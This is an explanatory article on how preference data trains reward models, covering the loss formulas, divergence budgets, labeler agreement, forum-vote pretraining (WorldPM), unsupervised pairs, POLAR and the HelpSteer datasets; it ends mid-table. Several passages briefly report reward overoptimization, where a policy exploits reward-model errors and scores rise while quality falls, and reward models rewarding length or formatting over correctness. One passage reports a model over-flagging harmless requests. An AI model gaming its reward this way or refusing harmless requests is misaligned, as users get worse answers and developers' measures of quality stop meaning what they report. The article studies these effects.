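# Scaling preference data for reward models: how much to collect, who should label it, and whether more of it improves alignment

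## How comparisons between answers become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model itself learns from preference pairs, also called comparisons, which each consist of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks the better answer. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback no longer always comes from humans.

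In 2020, a large preference dataset held about 65,000 pairs, and hired people had judged every one. By 2025, one dataset held 40 million pairs, and people had checked only a small part of it. Developers disagree about how to build these datasets. Some gather as many existing judgments as they can find, and some pay for fewer, more careful ones. Others use language models to label the pairs, sometimes with people guiding the models.

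Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers because the alternatives have drawbacks. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For some tasks, a program can supply the missing training signal by checking a sum or running code. But no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so a person has to judge it. People could write model answers for the assistant to imitate, but that takes skill and time. They could also grade answers from 1 to 10, but people use the scale differently, so one person might give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5.

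In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 900 such choices, made in under an hour, the team taught a simulated robot to do backflips without a hand-written scoring formula. Training on comparisons also worked better than training on scores in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. The stronger argument for comparisons is therefore that people can make them more consistently.

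A second reason to use a reward model is that an assistant produces far more answers during training than people could read. The reward model scores the answers in their place, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cut the human effort by a factor of roughly a thousand.

### From a prompt to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, includes a pair of summaries that labelers found hard to compare. In the post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. According to summary A, she is unsure whether to try on dresses and doubts her bridal party can get things done. According to summary B, she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. B is accurate but leaves out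 most of the post. A covers more, but the woman never quite says she has doubts about trying on dresses. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

The labelers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, without seeing the post, and then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The reward model was trained only on which summary they preferred, not how confident they were. Other teams have treated the strength of a preference differently. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies align their models, Anthropic's researchers left ties and the weakest preferences out of their 2022 data and weighted the remaining pairs equally. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers report that they kept four grades of preference and trained the reward model to score two answers further apart when the labeler had seen a bigger difference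 between them. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They run the prompt with answer A through it to get a score r(A), and the prompt with answer B to get r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

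P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and the formula converts this to a probability of 0.69 that a labeler prefers A. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate who will win.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The loss for a pair, the number that training tries to make small, is

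loss = −ln P(the answer that the labeler chose)

If the labeler chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. A reward model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Each training step changes the model's weights a little to lower the average loss. The push on a pair's score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so it is more than twice as strong here if the labeler chose B, the answer the model thought less likely (0.69, compared with 0.31 for A).

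For the wedding post, with seven votes split four to three, the loss is lowest when P(A) is 4/7, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.29. With a single vote for A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The rest of the data limits the gap, because the same weights have to fit thousands of other pairs, including some similar ones where a labeler chose the other way.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0. The formula also implies that labelers almost never prefer the lower-scoring answer when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted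 probability at 95%.

### From a score to a trained assistant

The policy is the language model that the scores will train or steer. In reinforcement learning it writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(answer) − β × ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

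The average of the logarithm over the trained policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it began. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The scores become unreliable on answers unlike those, and quality can fall while the score still rises, which is called overoptimization.

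A simpler method, best-of-N, involves no further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This too moves the assistant away from its starting point, and the usual formula for the distance is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. Roughly speaking, selection makes the chosen answers six times as probable as they were. The distance grows slowly with N, reaching 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to go up to N = 60,000 to reach a distance of about 10.

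*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit on the true divergence. For example, if a model answers only "yes" or "no", each half the time, and "yes" is better, picking the best answer can at most make it always say "yes". The true divergence then never exceeds 0.69, however many answers the model draws. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N tries, which is a fair assumption for long free-form text but not for short factual replies. The same paper shows that the best of N answers beats a single ordinary answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16.

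Gao and colleagues describe the divergence as "a resource to be spent", and a developer's limit on it can be called a divergence budget. Two reward models are best compared at the same budget, because a policy that has moved further has had more chance both to improve by following the scores and to exploit their errors. The comparison works only if both policies were trained by the same method. Stiennon and colleagues' final reinforcement learning policies had moved 14 and 18 units, far more than any of their best-of-N policies, but labelers judged the two methods' summaries about equally good when their average scores were equal.

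*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same pairs can train the policy without a separate reward model, and so without reinforcement learning. In the Bradley–Terry loss, DPO replaces each answer's reward score with β times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the starting policy. This comparison with the starting policy also replaces the divergence penalty.

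### What "more data" can mean

A team can enlarge a preference dataset in several ways, which add different information. In the wedding post example, it could collect other posts (more prompts) or have a model write a third and fourth summary of the same post (more answers per prompt). It could also compare every summary with every other instead of only A with B (more pairs), or ask another ten people to compare A and B (more labels per pair).

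InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, shows how much larger the number of pairs can be than the number of prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 training prompts could produce between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Many of these pairs are redundant, because if a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no judgments could carry. This redundancy caused a problem when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated. The reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones, after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by handling all the pairs from one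 prompt in the same training step.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that more varied prompts improved their reward model more than additional answers to the same prompts. They separately consider how many answers the policy generates per prompt during its own training. The reward model scores those answers, so generating more of them takes more computing time but no additional labels.

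Preference labels are more reliable when several people judge each pair. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, a single labeler agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The researchers still collected only one label for most pairs, because labeling one pair three times cost as much as labeling three pairs once.

### Where the prompt, the answers and the label come from

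A preference pair has three parts that can each come from a different source, human or model: the prompt, the answers, and the label. Terms such as "human data" and "synthetic data" don't specify who or what produced each part. For InstructGPT, models wrote the answers and a team of about 40 contractors labeled them, while the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors themselves. When a customer had written the prompt, the contractors were judging answers to someone else's request, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what the customer wanted. On the website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, the person who asks the question also votes on the two models' answers.

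*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used text written entirely by people. The prompts are questions on the forum network StackExchange, the answers are users' replies, and the reply with more net upvotes is labelled the better one, although nobody had set out to compare the two. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues had a policy write the answers and a large reward model label them. They treated that model's scores as the true preference, which let them measure things that would have been too expensive to measure with human labellers. Papers call such a model "gold", but "reference reward model" is less misleading because its scores are true only by definition.

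A "human label" may now be made with help from AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, let annotators consult search engines and strong language models, and required an AI-run test of whether code was correct. The annotators had to make the final judgment themselves. The team counts the result as human annotation, which is defensible, although labelers in 2020 worked differently.

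### How often two people agree

Two people who compare the same two answers choose the same one about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) and with the labelers 77% of the time (±2 points). Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who didn't. Later studies of assistant answers report similar rates. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72%, with half credit when one of the two annotators called a tie, and *HREF* (2024) reports an average of 67% over 11 kinds of task, ranging from about 60% to 74%.

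Only some of this disagreement is a matter of taste. The researchers in Stiennon's team agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest summaries and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. People miss details, and they weigh accuracy against coverage differently until someone makes the rule explicit.

Disagreement among labelers also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Developers measure accuracy on pairs held back from training, by counting how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the labeler chose. Usually only one person labels each pair, so even a model that always favored the answer most people would choose would be marked wrong whenever that person was in the minority.

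The ceiling depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose two labelers agree 73% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, about 84% of people favor the more popular answer on any given pair (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and the perfect model would measure 84%. If some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin flips, the perfect model would measure 73%, no better than a second labeler. The majority vote of three labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' data hints at which case is closer to the truth. Voting would not have raised agreement if the disputed pairs were all coin flips, and it should have raised agreement from 72% to about 78% if all pairs were equally hard. They saw 77%, so the ceiling was probably closer to 84% than to 73%, at least for their summaries.

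Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers outside it 69.6% of the time. The ceiling is somewhere between the mid-70s and the mid-80s rather than 100%, so there are perhaps a dozen points left to gain, and an improvement of two points is a good share of them.

Average accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 picked the labeler's choice 94% of the time when the labeler had called one answer significantly better, but 55% of the time when the labeler had seen a negligible difference or was unsure. Its average over the whole safety test was 64.5%. A test set with fewer near-ties would have raised that average without any change to the model, so accuracies measured on different collections of human labels can't be compared directly. Reward-model benchmarks,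 the standard test sets in this field, are meant to avoid this problem by using pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

### Dataset sizes, 2017 to 2026

The sizes below count preference pairs unless the row gives another unit.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Mostly contractors |
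| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Hired labelers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | About 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked answers each | About 40 contractors |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless sets, as counted in *Llama 2* | 2022 | 166,353 | Crowdworkers |
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | 100,000 | A reference reward model |
| Meta's own data for *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 | People following Meta's guidelines |
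| *Chatbot Arena* | 2024 | About 240,000 votes | Users of the website |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | About 15 million | Forum votes |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | 40 million, 26 million after curation | People for a small part; language models and reward models for the rest |

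## The case for volume: learning from millions of existing judgments

Some researchers want to scale preference data the way developers scaled the text for language models. A language model's loss falls as a power law in the amount of training text, so each doubling of the text cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, argue that reward models follow similar scaling laws, and that researchers have missed this because labels are expensive. Forum users have already supplied tens of millions of comparisons by voting on one another's replies, far more than hired labelers can provide. These votes are free but cruder than trained labelers' judgments. On this view, a large enough model will learn what millions of crude judgments have in common.

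### Forum votes as a warm-up for scarce labels

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried forum votes four years earlier. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and final training on a small set of human comparisons. StackExchange supplied 5.8 million pairs. The team scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. They paired only answers with different scores. Without the extra point, answers with 3 and 7 upvotes score 2 and 3 and can be paired, while answers with 5 and 6 upvotes both score 3 and cannot. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored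 text counted as better.

The extra stage helped most when human labels were scarce. With 500 comparisons for the final training, it clearly improved models above about a billion parameters, though not smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons the large models still gained, but less.

However, a model first trained on the comparisons alone did worse than one that had skipped this stage, once both had more than a few final-stage examples. Askell and colleagues suspected that the model had learned trivial cues such as length, and they fixed the problem by also training it to predict the text of the better answer. They also found that learning a ranking from one source can make it harder to learn a ranking from another. In an artificial test, they gave 676 symbols an arbitrary order, pretrained models on scrambled versions of that order, and then taught them the true one. After heavy scrambling,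 a pretrained model learned the true order more slowly than a model with no pretraining. Free votes can therefore do harm if they rank answers by a very different standard than the final-stage data.

Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2, which used paid labels, supported the case for volume. As new batches of human comparisons came in, the team retrained reward models of several sizes on everything collected so far. Accuracy was still rising when Meta had more than a million comparisons of its own, and larger models did better with the same data. Meta concluded that more labels would help further. But the later batches also contained answers from newer versions of the assistant, so the rise in accuracy combines the effects of more labels and newer answers.

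### Choosing a forum

For WorldPM (world preference modeling), Wang and colleagues added one vote to a reply's net upvotes if the asker had accepted it. They then randomly drew two replies to the same question that had different totals. Most StackExchange questions have only one reply and yield no pair. In one pair they used, someone asks whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. A reply with a counterexample had 16 votes, and one that began "yes" and then gave the condition under which the extension works had 6.

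Pairs separated by only a vote or two were still useful for training. Separate models trained on pairs with margins of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes performed about equally well overall. The model trained on the narrowest margins was 4 to 6 points behind on one benchmark and slightly ahead on another.

The choice of forum mattered much more. The team trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested the models on several reward-model benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model chose the better answer. "Known answers" are mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following tasks whose results a program or answer key can check.

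| Training pairs | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 62.9 |
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 |

The bottom row is good evidence for the volume view. A model trained only on votes on mathematics questions rated general conversation about as well as one trained on all of StackExchange, so the voters were evidently rewarding qualities that aren't specific to mathematics.

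The Quora results fit less well with a preference for quantity alone. A model trained on Quora votes scored 15 points lower on RewardBench than one trained on the same number of StackExchange votes. Wang and colleagues then removed every Quora pair on which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the voters, and a model trained on the remaining pairs did as well as the StackExchange model. The same filter barely changed the StackExchange results, which they attribute to that site's stricter moderation.

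They still advise against filtering. They argue that it passes the old model's preferences on to the new one, and that votes that seem to contradict each other may reflect real preferences. Their own test weakens this argument. Models trained only on the StackExchange pairs that the filter would have discarded picked the better answer 16% to 20% of the time on RewardBench and 35% to 36% of the time on the tasks with known answers, where random guessing would score 50% on both. Differences in taste can't fully explain the second result, because those tasks have one correct answer and one wrong one, and the models usually chose the wrong one. These votes do little damage in the full StackExchange data, presumably because the other votes outweigh them.

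### What improved over 15 million pairs

The team collected every usable StackExchange pair, about 15 million, and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets during training.

The cleanest result came from the three adversarial test sets, where loss fell as a power law for every model size. The worse answers in these sets look good, but some contain an inserted factual error, and others are incomplete or off topic despite being well written.

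The models' handling of length suggests why. Voters usually preferred the longer reply. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs where the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the data. A model can learn "longer is better" from relatively few pairs, but it needs many more to learn the exceptions. Adversarial tests consist of such exceptions, so a reward model trained on a small dataset may do well on ordinary pairs and still score a polished wrong answer too highly.

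On six sets of tasks with known answers, only the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved on all of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming and on following instructions, but its loss rose on graduate-level science questions and on a harder programming set. Wang and colleagues describe this as an ability that emerges with scale, but they tested nothing between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the ability could appear gradually anywhere in that range. Size plausibly matters here, since a model has to follow the physics to learn from votes which physics answer is right. On tests of subjective preference, the loss did not trend downward with more data at any model size.

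A lower loss doesn't always mean better choices. If a model scores the right answer 1 point above the wrong one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If further training widens the gap to 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13, but the model still makes the same choice. Best-of-N only uses the order of the scores, so it would not improve. Similarly, the 7-billion-parameter model's rising loss on science questions could come from wider score gaps on pairs it already got wrong, as well as from new mistakes.

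The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly at around 12.6 million pairs. The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the weights, spiked at the same moment and quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. Each pair was used only once, so the model can't have just memorized repeated examples. But they show the drop in a single run, and a change in the mix of incoming data or a brief training instability could look much the same. They later started further training from versions of the model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and the 5-million version, saved long before the drop, already gave a substantial benefit.

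### How many chosen pairs the votes are worth

Few developers would use a reward model trained on forum votes alone. Askell and colleagues made a more practical proposal, to train first on the votes and then on a dataset built for the purpose. Wang and colleagues tried this with three such datasets: HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators; about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, labeled by the language model GPT-4; and about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, which combines many public datasets, including UltraFeedback.

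The table shows the average accuracy of the 72-billion model, in percent, over the eight tests with well-defined answers for which they report results.

| Final training data | Without forum votes | After 15 million forum pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.2 | 75.5 | 3.3 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 78.1 | 79.0 | 0.8 |

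With 15 million forum votes added to its training, the model trained on 7,000 chosen pairs outperformed the one trained on 100,000 pairs without the votes, but stayed three points behind the one trained on 800,000. The comparison is only approximate because the three datasets also differ in quality and subject. Askell and colleagues also found, with much smaller datasets, that forum votes matter most to a team with few labels of its own.

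The gains were also uneven on safety tests, where the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. After large amounts of forum training, it became better at spotting harmful requests but also more likely to flag harmless ones that sounded dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Still, policies trained with WorldPM scored higher than those trained without it.

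### Pairs that nobody judged

If crude judgments are good enough, a reward model may not need judgments at all. Askell and colleagues had already tried replacing the worse comment in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model, so that the label showed only which comment a person had written. These pairs prepared the model better than the votes did on the two tests they report. They note that both tests contain model-written text, which may have given these pairs an advantage.

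Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, make preference pairs from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens (words or parts of words) and treat the first 512 tokens of each as a prompt and the rest as the better answer. The continuations of the other passages in the same batch count as worse answers, so each prompt in a batch of 32 passages comes with 31 comparisons. Their 11 million tokens make only about 7,000 passages but more than 200,000 comparisons.

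This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench 2 by 7.7 points at its peak, to about 36%. The model was still a weak judge, since most questions in that benchmark offer four answers and guessing would score about 25%. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already had instruction training reached 57%. Scores also rose on safety questions, although the training text was all mathematics.

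With the number of tokens fixed, the gain depended heavily on how Fan and colleagues built the pairs. It shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8 when they cut passages only at the ends of sentences. They explain that this discarded many passages and left each batch with text from unrelated pages, which is easy to tell apart. Cutting anywhere kept neighboring passages from the same page together, so a wrong continuation was often on the right topic and the model had to follow the argument to reject it. The gain was only 1.0 point with batches of 8 passages, which supply fewer wrong continuations per prompt.

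They also had to add a small penalty on the square of each score to keep the scores from growing too large. Without the penalty, the accuracy of best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems rose for small N, then fell below that of picking an answer at random. With it, accuracy rose with N and leveled off.

Fan and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter reward model built this way to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. Two Skywork reward models, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs, raised it to 41.9% and 43.9%. But when Fan and colleagues used their own model before any reward training, with random numbers in its final layer, the policy still reached 39.9%. Training on unlabeled web text therefore accounts for 2.1 points of the 15.2-point gain. It added about 1 point in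 each of their three other comparisons.

Unlabeled text saves a lot of money compared with human labels, but little compared with AI labels. The same team estimates that having GPT-4o write and label all the answers in a public collection of about 850,000 pairs would cost roughly $5,700.

### Learning to recognize who wrote an answer

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use a different free label, the identity of the model that wrote an answer. For each prompt, their method, POLAR, has one language model write two answers, A1 and A2, and another model write one, B1. The reward model reads the prompt and two of the answers, then scores how similar the models that wrote them are. It learns to score the pair A1 and A2 higher than the pair A1 and B1. Nobody has to judge which answer is better, so a developer can produce as many pairs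 as the computing budget allows.

The idea is based on a result about reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. The reward that would train a starting policy into a given target policy depends only on how the two policies' probabilities differ. A model that can measure how far an answer is from the target's behavior can therefore serve as a reward model, if someone supplies an example of that behavior.

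POLAR needs no human judgment in pretraining, the largest stage of training, but relies on it afterward. Annotators rank three answers to each prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. During policy training, every prompt also needs a reference answer from a person or a strong language model.

Dou and colleagues separated the contributions of these parts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and averaged its scores over 20 benchmarks:

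| Reward model used to train the policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Ordinary reward model trained on the human rankings | 59.7 |
| The same rankings, with reference answers | 60.8 |
| The same, after POLAR pretraining | 63.2 |

Pretraining on authorship contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points, more than the reference answers did. Most of the rest came from a conventional reward model trained on human rankings.

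POLAR also follows scaling laws. Across five models from 50 million to a billion parameters, the loss on held-out comparisons fitted

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower. The team found a similar law for computing power. Both fits assume that there is always enough data, so they support building larger reward models and leave open how much another million pairs would add.

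### Whether any kind of label will do

WorldPM's falling losses show that more votes from a well-moderated forum help a large model recognize both errors and correct answers. They don't show that adding just any kind of label would help. The Quora result is evidence against that broader claim, as are the discarded StackExchange votes, which reversed a model's judgment.

If a reward model can improve without human judgments, by matching passages to their continuations or answers to their authors, then some of WorldPM's gain may come from practice at comparing texts closely rather than from the voters' opinions. One could test this by training on the same StackExchange questions, with the top reply to each as the better answer and a reply to a neighboring question as the worse one. If the model improved nearly as much, the votes would be less valuable than they seem. They clearly carry some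 information of their own, though, because reversing them had a strong effect.

Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas, though neither repeats the 15-million-pair experiment. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* applies the web-text method to images by comparing a picture's original caption with an altered version. Only a single layer on top of a frozen language model learns from the pairs, so the choice of pairs determines what the reward model rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* increases the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and uses a single reference reward model to label them all. Using one labeler isolates the effect of quantity because it removes the differences between sources that mattered so much on Quora and StackExchange.

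## The case for small, carefully labeled sets

The opposite view is that a reward model learns more from a few thousand consistent human judgments than from a large mixed pool. A large language model can often tell a clear explanation from a muddled one before any reward training, so the labels mainly need to show which standard to apply. Labels that follow conflicting standards partly cancel out, and collecting more of them doesn't make the standard clearer.

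Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, looked for this effect in four public preference datasets. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. Larger samples usually raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often made no difference on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and sometimes lowered the score. On that benchmark, 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's helpful and harmless sets. The best dataset varied by task, however. The safety dataset was best on safety, Anthropic's on reasoning, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled, on chat. These results support matching the data to the task as much as they support keeping the dataset small.

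### Three people for every answer

The best-known small datasets come from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people graded every answer. Stiennon and colleagues had instead spread their budget over more pairs, most of which received only one label.

Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The team sorted them into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from each. They left out code and languages other than English because their roughly 1,000 annotators, all in the United States, lacked the expertise to judge them.

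Annotators read the two answers one after the other and graded each from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the three helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points, two more people graded the answer. The team kept the three sets of grades that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with everyone else. They also dropped any prompt whose remaining helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points. In all, they and their contractor threw away about half of the annotations.

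They measured consistency with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between two people's grades, so a 4-point difference counts 16 times as much as a 1-point difference. Kappa is 1 when the grades are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 once the team had clarified the guidelines and kept only the closest three grades, and to 0.791 after the final filtering.

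Some of that rise comes automatically from discarding labels that disagree. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three of them would always agree, and keeping only three matching choices would give a kappa of 1. The final figure therefore overstates how well two new annotators would agree.

A better test of the grades is how well a reward model performs after training on them. The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on four datasets. It scored 88.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, 79.1 on the volunteer-built Open Assistant set, 73.9 on Anthropic's much larger sets, and 66.1 on the first HelpSteer, for which NVIDIA had used one annotator per answer. Careful grading probably explains part of HelpSteer2's higher score, but its answers also came from newer and more varied models. On an optional part of RewardBench that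 draws on older preference datasets, all four models scored between 66.5 and 68.8, and the HelpSteer2 model came last.

### From grades to preferences

Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is a little better. The HelpSteer2 annotators therefore also compared the answers directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released these comparisons. Annotators could rate either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. They could not choose a tie, because the team wanted them to look for small differences, and they had to justify their choice in writing. When two answers had the same helpfulness grade, the annotators still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time.

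The team coded the choices from −3 to 3 and again kept the three closest. It dropped any pair for which these three spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair would be dropped. The team dropped another 22% because the average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 pairs, and kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Careful people presumably disagree on some of the dropped pairs, so a reward model trained on the rest learns little about such cases.

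The strength of each preference went into the loss:

loss = −m × ln P(the answer that the annotators chose)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. With a newer 70-billion-parameter Llama model, counting pairs this way raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Meta's method for Llama 2, which requires a wider score gap when the preference is stronger, left the score at 91.5. Starting from a model already trained on the helpfulness grades gave 93.7. A last adjustment to the model's weights gave 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on October 1, 2024.

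The same Llama model already had much of this ability, scoring 84.0 without any reward training. This fits the idea that a strong model needs only a few thousand examples to pick up a standard. The written justifications were less useful for training. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Writing them may still have made the annotators more careful, but the team did not test this.

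### Later tests and a larger dataset

The score of 94.1 was a poor predictor of performance on other benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues tested the same NVIDIA model on RewardBench and six newer benchmarks. It averaged 71.6 across all seven and 67.8 without RewardBench. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one, it scored 47.8, slightly worse than guessing.

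NVIDIA's researchers had by then stopped relying on RewardBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that right answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions put the result in a box, while wrong ones put it under a heading. A reward model could learn to tell them apart by format, without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 had also labeled the correct answer for some of the harder chat questions, which favored models trained on GPT-4's judgments. The best models already scored above 95, which left little room to improve.

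Their new dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor had before the team removed ties. Seventeen models wrote the answers, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared them. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. They could search the web but not consult a language model. As before, three to five people judged each pair.

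The team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets and evaluated it on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests for correct answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The HelpSteer set sizes include ties, which the team left out of training.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
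| HelpSteer3, other languages | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
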